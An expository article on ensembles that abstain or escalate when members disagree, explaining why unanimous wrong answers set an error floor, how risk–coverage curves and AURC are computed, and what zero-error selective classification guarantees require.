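# Residual error on the inputs an ensemble agrees on, in selective prediction and abstention

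## How an ensemble that abstains on disagreement works

An ensemble is a set of models, called members, that answer the same input. Most ensembles exist to improve accuracy by combining the members' answers, often by majority vote. A system can also use these answers to decide whether to respond. It gives the members' answer if they agree, and otherwise abstains (gives no answer) or escalates (passes the input to a person or a stronger system). Some of the answers it gives are still wrong, because the members sometimes agree on the same wrong answer.

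The option of declining to answer goes back to Chow (1957), who treated character recognition by machine as a problem of statistical inference and gave separate weights to errors, rejections and correct readings. His *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) described the optimum rule. As Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) formulate it in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, the rule is to abstain whenever the expected loss from answering an input exceeds a fixed penalty for rejecting it. Applying the rule requires knowing how likely each answer is to be wrong, and an ensemble uses a vote among its members as a substitute for that knowledge.

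Engineers use such votes in cascades, where a group of small models answers the inputs it agrees on and passes the rest to a larger, more expensive model. Kolawole, Dennis and colleagues (2024) do this in *Agreement-Based Cascading for Efficient Inference*. People who evaluate AI systems use panels of language models to judge other models' output, and they often treat consensus among the judges as strong evidence. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) criticise this habit in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* because the judges share errors. In scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems whose answers people cannot check one by one, disagreement between models could be an easy way to flag answers that need a closer look. Gorbett and Jana (2026) propose this use in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*.

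### Where the members come from

A developer can build an ensemble by training the same kind of model several times and changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random parts of training, such as the starting weights. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021) reports results for ensembles of up to twenty such models. Under the paper's acceptance rule, ensembles of twenty abstained on 16.5% of the inputs in a German credit dataset and 2.4% in Adult, another standard benchmark dataset.

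Retraining a large language model several times costs too much for most users, so they usually run one model repeatedly. A language model picks each word at random from a probability distribution, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, drew eight samples per medical exam question from a model with eight billion parameters and used them as the members of an ensemble.

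Another way to get several answers from one model is to reorder the prompt. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) tests Jev, a model that chooses among candidate answers, by presenting each question in eight ways and recording whether it picks the same candidate every time. If a model favours the first candidate listed, its choice will change when the order changes, but reordering won't reveal a false fact the model has learned, because it will pick the false candidate wherever it appears in the list.

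Finally, the members can be different models. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had four models from different families (Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5) each solve every problem once.

Each of these constructions keeps something fixed across members, such as the training data, the weights or the wording of the question. An error that comes from the fixed part will tend to recur in every member, and a vote among them will not expose it.

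### One input, five members

Take the question "How many days after 3 March is 1 May?", to which the right answer is 59, and an ensemble of five.

The system first collects an answer from each member separately. If members see one another's work before they vote, agreement may only mean that some of them deferred to the others. A related problem arises when a system repeats the vote until its members agree. In the medical system that Wang and colleagues studied, eight candidates answer, retrieve documents if they disagree, and answer again until they are unanimous or eight rounds have passed. The first-round vote was informative, but the final vote, which is unanimous on every question that converged, separated right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance.

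Suppose the five members return "59", "59 days", "fifty-nine", "It is 59 days later" and "60". The system has to decide which answers count as the same. A program that compares the text literally finds five different answers and escalates a question on which four members agree. One that extracts and compares the numbers finds a group of four and a group of one. Liu compares mathematical answers by symbolic equality and multiple-choice answers by the chosen letter. For computer programs, he counts two as agreeing if they produce identical outputs on a shared set of about 25 test inputs per problem.

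Agreement is harder to detect in free text, since two good summaries of an article rarely share a sentence. Soiffer, Kolawole and Smith (2025), in *Semantic Agreement Enables Efficient Open-Ended LLM Cascades*, score the similarity of every pair of answers and then average each answer's similarity to all the others. The system returns the answer with the highest average if that average is high enough, and otherwise defers to a larger model. A matching rule that is too strict wastes money on needless escalation, but one that is too loose is more dangerous because it counts different answers as agreeing. Wang and colleagues met this problem when they compared the written reasons behind the answers. Full explanations shared so much vocabulary that similarity of topic hid logical disagreement, so they compared only the concluding claims.

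Counting comes next. Four of the five members gave 59, so the leading answer has a vote share of 0.8. In symbols, with *k* members, an input *x* and a leading answer *H*(*x*),

vote(*x*) = (number of members whose answer is *H*(*x*)) / *k*.

The system compares this share with a threshold. It escalates the question if the threshold is unanimity and answers 59 if the threshold is three quarters. Kolawole and colleagues choose the threshold using a small set of data that the models have not seen, and their cascade sends a question to the next tier of models when the share is below the threshold. Wang and colleagues intend escalated questions to go to a clinician.

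Now suppose all five members count both the first day and the last, so each returns 60. The vote share is 1, the maximum, so the system gives this wrong answer whatever the threshold.

### What a split vote proves and a unanimous vote leaves open

If a question has exactly one right answer, members that give different answers cannot all be right, so a split vote proves that at least one member is wrong, even without labels (an answer key). If the largest group giving the same answer has *m* of the *k* members, at least *k* − *m* members are wrong, because at most one group can have the right answer. Among five members, a split of four to one proves at least one error, and a split of two, two and one proves at least three.

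This is the main reason for using disagreement at all. Labels are expensive, and for new inputs they do not exist. The obvious alternative, a model's own confidence, fails on what Gorbett and Jana call confident errors: a model that is certain of a wrong answer gives no warning. Their remedy does not even require a vote. A second model reads the first model's answer, and the system measures how improbable the second model finds its words. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, this measure scored 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation of right answers from wrong ones. The first model's own uncertainty scored 0.59. (The argument from a split vote does weaken for tasks such as summarising, where several different answers can all be good. Disagreement there is a hint of trouble and proves nothing.)

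Unanimous agreement does not guarantee a correct answer. When the vote is unanimous, the lower bound *k* − *m* on the number of wrong members is zero, but either none or all of them are wrong. Liu found unanimous wrong answers in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science problems. One question asks for the number of revolutions a particle makes in a synchrocyclotron, a type of accelerator. All four models set up the calculation in the same way and got 2,500, but the answer key has 3,536. The two numbers differ by a factor of about √2, which a shared modelling assumption explains much better than four identical arithmetic errors.

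When an ensemble is unanimous, no score computed from the votes alone can separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Wang and colleagues drew eight samples for each question in MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. In the first round, all eight samples agreed on 746 questions, and they were wrong on 100 of those. Because the vote was eight to nil on all 746, any score based only on the votes must give them the same value.

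*Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (2017) contains a more general version of this point for yes-or-no questions. Suppose we explain a record of votes with a set of true answers and an error rate for each member. If we reverse every true answer and replace every error rate *e* with 1 − *e*, the new explanation fits the votes exactly as well. Five members that always agree are thus consistent with five perfect members and with five that are wrong every time. Choosing between these explanations requires something beyond the votes, which in practice is the assumption that members are right more often than not. That assumption is usually safe for a whole collection of inputs, but it can be false for a particular kind of input within the collection, and we can't tell which kind from the votes.

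If an ensemble's members make mistakes independently, their wrong answers rarely coincide, so an answer they agree on is probably right. But if they tend to make the same mistakes, they can agree on a wrong answer. The accuracy of unanimous answers therefore varies with the questions. Liu's panel was right on 99.5% of its unanimous answers to one set of competition mathematics problems and on 76.9% of those to GPQA. Running the panel requires no labels, as Liu points out, but predicting how often it will be wrong requires a sample of questions with known answers.

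### Coverage, selective risk and two meanings of "floor"

Two numbers describe any system that may abstain. Coverage, *c*, is the share of inputs the system accepts (answers without escalation). Selective risk is the error rate on those accepted inputs. Franc and colleagues define selective risk more generally as the average loss on accepted inputs, which equals the error rate when the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Neither number means much without the other, since a system can reach a selective risk of zero by answering one easy question and abstaining on the rest. The risk–coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage.

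The unanimous set consists of the inputs on which every ensemble member gives the same answer. *Verification-Aided Deep Ensemble Selection* (2022) calls these inputs "agreement points". A shared error is an input on which every member gives the same wrong answer. The figures below come from Liu's four-model panel on the 198 questions of GPQA, and the whole-number counts are calculated from the proportions he reports.

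| Term | Definition | Value on GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous set | Inputs on which every member gives the same answer | 26 questions |
| Coverage (*c*) if the system demands unanimity | Unanimous set ÷ all inputs | 26/198 = 0.131 |
| Shared errors | Inputs on which every member gives the same wrong answer | 6 questions |
| Shared-error rate (*u*) | Shared errors ÷ all inputs | 6/198 = 0.030 |
| Error floor (*u*/*c*) | Shared errors ÷ unanimous set | 6/26 = 0.231 |

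If the system accepts three votes out of four, coverage rises to 62 questions, of which 19 have wrong answers, a selective risk of 0.306. The shared-error rate stays at 0.030 because the same six questions still have four identical wrong answers. Requiring unanimity again lowers selective risk to 0.231. Raising the vote threshold can't lower it further, because four out of four is the strictest threshold possible with four members, which explains the word "floor".

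The small counts call for some caution. When Liu inspected the six shared errors, two were grading mistakes. In one, the panel's answer to a titration problem matched the key but put the two numbers in a sentence, and the grading program did not recognise it. Without those two, the shared-error rate is 4/198, or 0.020, and the error floor is 4/26, or 0.154. Deciding which answers count as the same therefore matters both when the system compares members with each other and when someone compares them with the key.

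Papers use "floor" for both of the last two quantities in the table. Liu's "shared-error floor" is *u*, a share of all inputs. His value is 0.030, but 23% of the answers the panel releases under a unanimity rule are wrong. The two quantities differ by a factor of 1/*c*, so confusing them matters most when the members seldom agree. The gap is smaller for Jev, which chose the same candidate in all eight presentations on nearly three fifths of the questions. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* reports shared errors on 21.2–22.4% of all questions and 36.7–37.9% of the unanimous ones. The condition that Kolawole and colleagues set for a safe cascade also limits accepted wrong answers as a share of all inputs, so a reader has to divide by coverage to get the corresponding limit on the error rate of accepted answers. An operator can use *u* to estimate how many unanimous mistakes will go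 out over a year's traffic, but the relevant number for a person about to act on one unanimous answer is *u*/*c*.

*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) uses "error floor" in a different sense, for an ensemble that never abstains. There it means the error rate that the ensemble's combined answer approaches as more members with correlated errors join.

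## Drawing the risk–coverage curve and counting the errors that remain

A single acceptance rule gives one value of coverage and one of selective risk. An operator choosing between rules, or anyone comparing two ensembles, needs all the pairs that each ensemble can produce. The risk–coverage curve shows these pairs. How many errors a filter on disagreement removes, and how many it keeps, can be calculated from the curve's points.

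### From labelled answers to a curve

Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, draw the curve from labelled data that they kept separate from the training data. For an ensemble that votes, the steps are these:

1. Run every member on each labelled input. Record the leading answer, its vote share and whether it matches the key.
2. Sort the inputs by vote share, highest first.
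3. Set the threshold at the highest vote share, accept every input that reaches it, and compute coverage and selective risk.
4. Lower the threshold to the next vote share that occurs in the data and compute both numbers again. Continue until the system accepts everything.
5. Plot the pairs, with coverage on the horizontal axis and selective risk on the vertical axis.

At its right-hand end, where coverage is 1, the curve gives the error rate of a system that never abstains. Geifman and colleagues plot the curve for a single image classifier on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The classifier is wrong on about 29% of all images, but on only about 6% of the half it is most confident about.

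The remaining calculations use a made-up ensemble of three models that answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions by majority vote. On each question, the models either all agree or split two to one. Suppose they all agree on 800 questions, and the majority answer is wrong on 100 of the 1,000, including 40 on which they all agree.

| Vote | Questions | Wrong answers | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three to nil | 800 | 40 | 5% |
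| Two to one | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| All questions | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |

This ensemble's curve has just two points. If the system answers only when all members agree, coverage is 0.8 and selective risk is 5%. If it answers everything, coverage is 1 and selective risk is 10%.

### The area under the curve

Many papers summarise the curve by the area under it, AURC, which Geifman and colleagues proposed as a measure of how well a confidence score ranks answers. Sort the *n* inputs by score, highest first, and let *r*ₖ be the error rate among the first *k*. Then

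AURC = (*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₙ) / *n*.

This is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage, so a lower value is better.

The area under the curve means little until we know the best and worst values to expect. A score that carries no information accepts inputs in random order, so its expected risk equals the overall error rate, *e*, at every coverage, and the area is also *e*. A perfect score would accept every right answer before any wrong one, so its risk would be zero up to a coverage of 1 − *e* and 1 − (1 − *e*)/*c* at any higher coverage *c*. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, call this limit the perfect-ordering bound. Geifman and colleagues approximate the area under it as *e* + (1 − *e*) ln(1 − *e*). For an error rate of 10%, this is 0.005, compared with 0.100 for a random order.

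Excess AURC is the measured area under the risk–coverage curve minus the perfect area. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a paper on identifying molecules from mass spectra, also divides this excess by the difference between the random and perfect areas, so 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than chance.

The area under the risk–coverage curve averages risk over all coverages, so it can hide how a score performs at the coverage an operator needs. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) compared several confidence scores for an image classifier that got 708 of 10,000 test images wrong. One score was entropy, which measures how widely the classifier spreads its probability over the possible classes. Another combined entropy and the top probability with the distance between an image's internal representation and the average for its predicted class. The area was 0.0086 for entropy and 0.0136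 for the combination, where lower is better. Among the 5,000 images ranked most trustworthy by each score, there were 8 errors with entropy and 34 with the combination. At 90% coverage, though, the counts were 281 and 286, so an operator who needs that coverage would have little reason to prefer either score.

AURC puts most of its weight on the most confident predictions. In *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2024) prove that it is an error rate in which each error is weighted by −ln(1 − *G*), where *G* is the share of inputs whose score is no higher. An error in the middle of the ranking has a weight of 0.69, and one at the 99th percentile has a weight of 4.6. Any ranking by votes puts shared errors at the top. Averaged over the unanimous set, the weight is 1 − ln *c*, which is 1.22 in the example. That is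 about eleven times the average weight of an error on a split vote, which is 0.11.

(Zhou and colleagues also describe a variant, AUGRC, which counts accepted errors as a share of all inputs. On that version of the plot the unanimous set sits at *u*, or 4% in the example, and not at *u*/*c*, or 5%.)

#### Ties

Votes give many inputs the same score, which most confidence scores avoid. The formula for AURC assumes that every input has a different score, but in the example 800 inputs are tied. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) found that an existing program treated each tied input as a separate step on the curve. The path between two real points then depends on the arbitrary order of the tied inputs, which adds noise.

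The effect can be large for a vote count. In the example, the same ensemble with the same answers has an area of about 0.016 if the 40 shared errors happen to come last among the 800 unanimous questions in the data file. If they come first, the area is about 0.17, which is worse than random.

One remedy is to plot a single point for each distinct score, as *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* does. Gogulapati gives tied inputs the risk we would expect if their order were random. Suppose the system has already accepted *t* inputs with *a* errors, and the next group has *g* tied inputs with *b* errors. After the system accepts *j* of them, the expected risk is

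(*a* + *jb*/*g*) / (*t* + *j*).

This gives the example an area of 0.055, about halfway between perfect ordering and chance.

At the left-hand end of the curve, where a rule accepts nothing, selective risk is zero divided by zero, and Gogulapati leaves it undefined. Recording it as zero would make a system that never answers look perfect. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* found a second program in which the risk dropped to zero beyond the last real point, which favours methods whose lowest possible coverage is high, such as a vote count. The paper's own program keeps the risk at its last measured value down to zero coverage. In the example, drawing a straight line from 5% risk at a coverage of 0.8 to zero at the origin instead would halve the area under that stretch.

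### Why the curve stops at the unanimous set

An ensemble of *M* members can sort inputs into at most *M* levels by the number of votes for the most popular answer. Three members voting on yes-or-no questions give two levels, 3–0 and 2–1. Each level adds one point to the risk–coverage curve, and the leftmost point covers only the inputs on which all members agree.

Suppose the operator in the example wants an error rate below 5% and is willing to answer only 400 questions. The votes don't distinguish between unanimous questions, so the system has to pick 400 of the 800 at random. Those 400 will contain about 20 of the 40 errors, which is again 5%. A particular draw might contain 15 or 25 by chance, but the expected risk is the same at half the coverage. To the left of the unanimous set, the curve for a vote count is therefore flat at the error floor, *u*/*c*.

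The 5% floor is a limit of the vote count, and a more detailed score could go below it. Suppose each model also reports a probability for its answer, and the average probability tends to be lower on the 40 shared errors than on the 760 right answers. Accepting the 400 unanimous questions with the highest averages would then leave fewer than 20 errors, a rate below 5%. With a perfect ranking, the system could answer 900 of the 1,000 questions without a mistake, since the majority is right on 900.

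Some of the remaining error may come from the task itself. Rabanser and Papernot divide the gap between a real curve and one with perfect ordering into several parts. One is ranking error, which arises when a score puts likely mistakes ahead of likely successes. Another comes from inputs whose correct label is partly random, so nothing in the input could show which answers will be wrong. Better scores reduce ranking error but cannot reduce the error from this randomness.

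Rescaling the vote does not improve the curve either. An operator could learn from labelled data that a three-to-nil vote has a 95% chance of being right, and show users that figure. It would be more informative than "unanimous", but all 800 questions would still have the same score. Rabanser and Papernot reach the same conclusion about confidence scores in general. Improving the curve requires reordering the inputs, and methods that only stretch or compress a score rarely do that, so they do little to close the gap.

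### What the filter removes and what it keeps

The next table compares the example system when it answers everything and when it answers only unanimous questions.

| | Answer everything | Answer only if unanimous |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted questions | 1,000 | 800 |
| Wrong answers | 100 | 40 |
| Selective risk | 10% | 5% |
| Shared errors as a share of accepted errors | 40% | 100% |
| Shared errors as a share of accepted questions | 4% | 5% |

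The filter halved the error rate by removing the 60 errors on which the models disagreed, along with 140 right answers. It removed none of the 40 shared errors, because a shared error has the highest possible vote. Before filtering, disagreement among the models could have warned a user about 60% of the wrong answers, but it cannot flag any of those that remain.

In the last row, the proportion of accepted answers that are shared errors rises from 4% to 5%, even though the overall error rate among accepted answers falls. The proportion rises because the number of shared errors stays the same while the number of accepted questions shrinks.

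Stricter thresholds accept fewer inputs but keep every shared error. If *u* is the shared-error rate and the system accepts a share *c* of all inputs, shared errors make up *u*/*c* of the accepted inputs, and this fraction can only grow as *c* falls. If there are any shared errors, their share of the accepted *errors* also rises, from *u*/*e* at full coverage, where *e* is the overall error rate, to 1 at unanimity. An auditor who finds that every remaining error is shared has therefore learned nothing about whether the filter works, because the same would be true of a filter that cut the error rate from 10% to 0.1%.

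### When filtering makes the error rate worse

Whether the filter works depends on a comparison between two shares. The unanimous set has a selective risk of *u*/*c*. This is lower than the overall error rate if *u*/*c* < *e*, or, rearranging,

*u*/*e* < *c*.

The left-hand side is the share of all errors that are unanimous, and the right-hand side is the share of all inputs that are unanimous. Filtering lowers the error rate only if errors are less likely than inputs in general to be unanimous. In the example, 40% of errors and 80% of questions remain after filtering, so the error rate is multiplied by 0.4/0.8, which halves it.

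Suppose there are the same 100 errors, 40 of them unanimous, but the models agree on only 350 questions. The filter still keeps 40% of the errors but only 35% of the questions. The selective risk of the unanimous set is 40/350, or 11.4%, which is higher than the 10% error rate of a system that never abstains. The two rates would be equal if the models agreed on 400 questions.

In this version of the example, the answers the filter keeps are wrong more often (11.4%) than the answers it discards (9.2%). The models split on 650 questions, and the majority is right on 590 of them because only one model erred and the other two outvoted it. The filter discards these correct answers along with the rest of the split votes. It keeps the unanimous answers, including those where all three models make the same mistake.

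An overly strict matching rule could produce the same pattern in free text, because it would miss agreement between right answers that are worded differently. A shared mistake would still match exactly if it were a single wrong number that every member got from the same formula. The filter would then reject many right answers and let the mistake through.

The inequality may hold over all the questions an ensemble handles but fail for one kind of question, so each kind that matters is worth checking separately.

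### Sending the rejected inputs elsewhere

So far the rejected questions have simply gone unanswered. If the system escalates them, its users receive an answer to every question, and the relevant number is the error rate of the whole system. Let *q* be the error rate of the person or stronger model that handles the escalated inputs. Then

whole-system error = *u* + (1 − *c*)*q*.

Even a perfect reviewer, with *q* = 0, leaves an error rate of *u*. In the example this is 4%, because the reviewer corrects all 60 errors among the split votes but never sees the other 40. Spending more on the reviewer can therefore remove at most 60% of the system's errors. Reducing the rest requires changing the members or checking answers on which they agree.

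Escalation can be worthwhile even when the filter makes the accepted answers worse. With 350 unanimous questions, a perfect reviewer again brings the whole-system error from 10% down to 4%. Escalation reduces the whole-system error only if the reviewer does better on the split questions than the majority vote would. When the models agree on 800 questions, the majority is wrong on 30% of the rest, so almost any competent reviewer is an improvement. When they agree on 350, the majority is wrong on only 9.2% of the rest. A reviewer with a 5% error rate would bring the whole-system error to 5% after 200 reviews in the first case, and to 7.25% after 650 reviews in the second.

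The reviewer may itself be an ensemble. Liu tested a cascade that runs two models first and adds two more if they disagree. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, it escalated 11% of the problems and answered 95.6% of the whole set correctly. Running all four models on every problem gave the same accuracy, but the cascade averaged 2.2 model calls per problem instead of 4. It makes fewer calls because it skips the other two models when the first two agree, so it returns any wrong answer they share without further checking.

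### Curves from a panel of four language models

Liu's July 2026 study gives enough figures to test the inequality on real data. He reports three points of the curve for each of seven benchmarks, all from the same panel of four models. GSM8K contains school arithmetic problems, AIME is an American mathematics competition, and MMLU-Pro is a broad knowledge test with ten options per question. The last column is calculated from his figures.

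| Benchmark | Risk, answering everything | At least three of four agree: coverage / risk | All four agree: coverage / risk | Share of all errors that are unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 2.7% | 98.8% / 2.1% | 93.5% / 1.5% | about 52% |
| MATH-500 | 4.4% | 94.2% / 1.5% | 85.0% / 0.5% | 9% |
| OlympiadBench | 26.6% | 71.8% / 11.2% | 53.4% / 7.5% | 15% |
| AIME 2024 | 30.0% | 50.0% / 0% | 33.3% / 0% | 0% |
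| AIME 2025 | 56.7% | 40.0% / 0% | 20.0% / 0% | 0% |
| GPQA | 63.1% | 31.3% / 30.6% | 13.1% / 23.1% | 5% |
| MMLU-Pro | 54.2% | 77.7% / 44.1% | 48.0% / 29.8% | 26% |

On every benchmark the share of errors that are unanimous is smaller than the share of questions that are unanimous, so the filter lowered the error rate all seven times. The reversal is possible in theory, but there is no sign of it here. (The perfect scores on AIME are weaker evidence than they look, since each year's set has 30 problems and the panel was unanimous on only 16 of the 60.)

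The filter's benefit varies widely, and the overall error rate predicts it poorly. The panel had similar accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH-500 (about 96% on one and 97% on the other). The filter cut the error rate by a factor of nine on MATH-500 but by less than half on GSM8K, because about half of the panel's mistakes there were unanimous.

On GPQA and MMLU-Pro the filter removes most of the errors and still leaves a selective risk that few applications could accept. On MMLU-Pro, unanimous answers were right only 70.2% of the time, even less often than on GPQA. Liu blames the MMLU-Pro result on the fixed list of options, which leads models that are wrong to pick the same wrong option. (An overall error rate of 54% is surprisingly high for models of this standard, so faulty grading may account for some of it.)

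On MMLU-Pro, shared errors also make up a larger fraction of the remaining errors as the system requires more agreement. Of the 1,000 questions in Liu's sample, the panel answered 542 wrongly, 143 of them unanimously. These shared errors were 26% of all errors. When the system requires three votes out of four, it accepts 343 wrong answers, and 42% of them are shared errors. When it requires all four votes, every remaining error is shared. Shared errors also rise from 14% of accepted questions to 18% with three votes and 30% with four.

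An operator choosing between two thresholds can compare them by looking at the questions that only the looser one accepts. On MATH-500, relaxing the rule from four votes to three raises coverage from 85% to 94.2% and lowers accuracy from 99.5% to 98.5%. The looser rule accepts 46 more problems and 5 more errors, so the added answers are wrong about 11% of the time, over twenty times the rate of the unanimous ones. The choice depends on that 11%, since both rules accept the unanimous answers. On MMLU-Pro, the same relaxation adds 297 questions, and about two thirds of the added answers are wrong.

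### Where an ensemble's improvement comes from

An ensemble usually has a better risk–coverage curve than a single model. Ding, Cao and Luo (2023), in *Top-Ambiguity Samples Matter*, traced this improvement to the inputs on which the members diverge. They used ensembles of five neural networks that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data, and tested them on three image datasets and three text datasets. Each ensemble averages the probabilities its networks give each possible answer, chooses the answer with the highest average and uses that average as its confidence score.

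Ding and colleagues measured how far the members' probabilities differed on each test input and split the inputs at the median. They then built two hybrids. The first used the ensemble on the half where the members differed more and a single member on the other half, and the second did the reverse. On all six datasets, the first hybrid's curve almost coincided with the full ensemble's, and the second's almost coincided with the single member's. Averaging the five networks therefore had almost no benefit on the inputs where they already agreed.

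Ding and colleagues explain the result with a simplified model with two kinds of input. On "definite" inputs all members give the same probabilities, and on "ambiguous" inputs they may differ. For the average of five probabilities to reach 0.99, each must be at least 0.95, so one lower probability is enough to keep an input out of the top of the ranking. They prove that the chance of an ambiguous input scoring at least *t* shrinks in proportion to (1 − *t*)^*M* as *t* approaches 1, where *M* is the number of members. Ambiguous inputs therefore rank lower, and definite ones take their place. The accepted set improves if a member makes fewer confident mistakes on definite inputs than on ambiguous ones, which held in their tests.

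This argument does not extend to shared errors. On a definite input, all five members give the same answer with the same confidence, so averaging changes neither, whether the answer is right or wrong. Ding and colleagues' upper bound on the ensemble's selective risk therefore has two parts. The first comes from ambiguous inputs that still get a high score, and it vanishes as the threshold approaches 1. The second is a single member's selective risk on definite inputs, which averaging does not change. In this model, the ensemble's residual error is the error rate of one network on the inputs where all the networks agree.

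Their theorem guarantees an improvement only below some unspecified level of coverage. In the experiments, the ensemble had lower risk than a single member at every coverage on five of the six datasets. On the sixth, MRPC, where the task is to tell whether two sentences mean the same thing, the single member did better at around 30% and 90% coverage. Ding and colleagues suspect noise. The MRPC test set has only about 400 examples, so at 30% coverage the system has accepted about 120, and a single mistake changes the selective risk by almost a percentage point. The low-coverage end of any risk–coverage curve has this weakness because it is calculated from the fewest inputs.

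Divergence in their sense also captures finer differences than a split vote does. Two networks that give "cat" probabilities of 0.99 and 0.60 cast the same vote, but their probabilities differ a good deal. An average of probabilities can therefore rank inputs within the unanimous set, and Ding and colleagues' curves continue well to the left of the point where a curve based on vote counts would have to stop. But the average cannot separate inputs the networks get right from inputs they get wrong with equal confidence.

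## What agreement can guarantee, and under which assumptions

Under strict enough assumptions, unanimous agreement proves that an answer is right. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, describe a system that never makes a mistake on an input it accepts. Their proof assumes that the training labels are correct and that the true rule is among those the system considers. It also requires agreement among all the rules that fit the training data, whereas an ordinary ensemble checks only a handful. Without these conditions, agreement gives a weaker guarantee, often of something other than correctness.

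### The consistent selective strategy

Suppose engineers want to predict whether a component will fail at a given temperature. They know that it fails at or above some fixed temperature *t* and survives below it, but they don't know *t*. A system's hypothesis class is the set of rules it can choose from, and here it contains one rule for each possible *t*. In six tests between 0 and 100 degrees, the component survives at 20, 35 and 48 degrees and fails at 57, 70 and 90.

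Any *t* above 48 and no higher than 57 fits all six results. The rules that fit every training example form the version space. El-Yaniv and Wiener's consistent selective strategy answers only where all of these rules agree. At 30 degrees every rule predicts survival, and at 80 every rule predicts failure, so the strategy answers both. At 52 degrees, the rule with *t* = 50 predicts failure and the rule with *t* = 55 predicts survival, so it abstains. If new inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 100 degrees, its coverage, the share of inputs it answers, is 91%.

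The proof that it makes no errors is short:

1. The training labels are correct, so the true rule fits every training example.
2. The true rule belongs to the hypothesis class, so it is in the version space.
3. The system answers only where all rules in the version space agree, so its answer is always the true rule's answer.

The result holds with certainty, and nothing in the proof depends on how common each input is.

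No other system with guaranteed zero error can answer more inputs. Suppose one predicted failure at 52 degrees. If the true *t* were 55, the six tests would have come out the same and the prediction would be wrong. Predicting survival would be wrong if the true *t* were 50. El-Yaniv and Wiener use this argument to prove that their strategy has the highest possible coverage. They also point out that the usual method, setting a threshold on a confidence score, does not produce the best acceptance rule.

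How much the system answers depends on the hypothesis class. For a class of *N* rules and *m* randomly drawn training examples, they show that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

coverage ≥ 1 − (*N* ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / *m*.

If *t* had to be a whole number from 1 to 100, then 1,000 tests would give coverage of at least 92.8% with 95% probability.

Infinite classes have no such general guarantee. El-Yaniv and Wiener construct a case with linear classifiers, which separate two kinds of point with a straight line. The points lie on two arcs that bulge towards each other. No matter how many points the system has trained on, some line fits them all but puts the next point on the wrong side, so the system abstains on practically everything. The case is contrived, but for data drawn from a mixture of bell-shaped clusters, they prove that coverage approaches 100% as the training set grows.

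### Wrong labels and missing rules

The proof no longer holds if even one label is wrong. Suppose the true *t* is 52, but someone records the survival at 48 degrees as a failure. The rules that fit the records now have *t* above 35 and no higher than 48. They all predict failure at 50 degrees, but the component survives there, so the system gives a unanimous wrong answer.

The proof also fails if the hypothesis class lacks the true rule. Suppose the component becomes brittle in the cold and also fails below 10 degrees. The engineers ran no tests below 20 degrees, so every threshold between 48 and 57 still fits the data perfectly. All of these rules predict survival at 5 degrees, and nothing in the training data or the votes indicates that they are wrong.

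A learning problem is agnostic if the labels may be noisy and the true rule may lie outside the class. In *Agnostic Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener write that perfect classification "appears to be out of reach" in this setting, and they aim instead to do as well as the best rule in the class, the one with the lowest true error rate. In *Agnostic Pointwise-Competitive Selective Classification*, Wiener and El-Yaniv (2015) state this goal more precisely as giving the same answer as that rule on every accepted input.

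Their method starts by finding the rule with the fewest errors on the training data. It then keeps every rule whose training error is within a certain margin of that minimum, and it answers only where all the rules it kept agree. The margin allows for the difference between a rule's error on a sample and its true error, so the best rule is very probably among those kept. If it is, any answer they all give is also the best rule's answer. (This guarantee holds only with high probability, because an unlucky training sample could make the best rule look bad enough to be dropped.)

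A system guaranteed to match the best rule on the inputs it accepts will repeat that rule's mistakes on those inputs. In the example with cold failures, if temperatures are evenly spread, the best threshold is still 52, and it is wrong on the 10% of inputs below 10 degrees. If the system accepts 90% of inputs, including all the cold ones, its selective risk is 10/90, or 11%. This is higher than the best rule's 10% error rate without abstention, even though the system has met its guarantee.

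The margin can also be very wide. For a threshold on a line, with 10,000 labelled examples and 95% confidence, Wiener and El-Yaniv's formula gives a margin of more than 20 percentage points. In this example, moving the threshold by one degree changes the error rate by one point, so the system would have to keep thresholds from about 32 to 72 degrees and abstain on over 40% of inputs. With perfect labels and the right hypothesis class, the same number of examples would leave roughly 0.02% of the range undecided. The formula covers the worst case. A much smaller margin may work in practice, but the proof would not apply to it.

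### Agreement among five members and agreement among all

Even with perfect labels and the right hypothesis class, an ordinary ensemble contains only a few of the rules that fit the data. In the original example, suppose five members learn thresholds of 49, 50, 50, 51 and 53. They all predict failure at 55 degrees. But a threshold of 56 also fits the six tests, and if it is the true one, all five are wrong about 55 degrees.

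Adding members helps if they are drawn at random from the rules that fit the training data. If a tenth of those rules disagree with the rest on some input, five random members include none of them 59% of the time, and it takes 29 members to bring that below 5%. Even then, agreement does not prove that the prediction is correct, since the true rule could be the only one that disagrees.

Members trained in the same way are not a random draw either. A support vector machine, a standard classifier, places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples, which here would always be at 52.5 degrees. Five copies would agree at every temperature, so the ensemble would never abstain, although the data don't determine the answer between 48 and 57 degrees.

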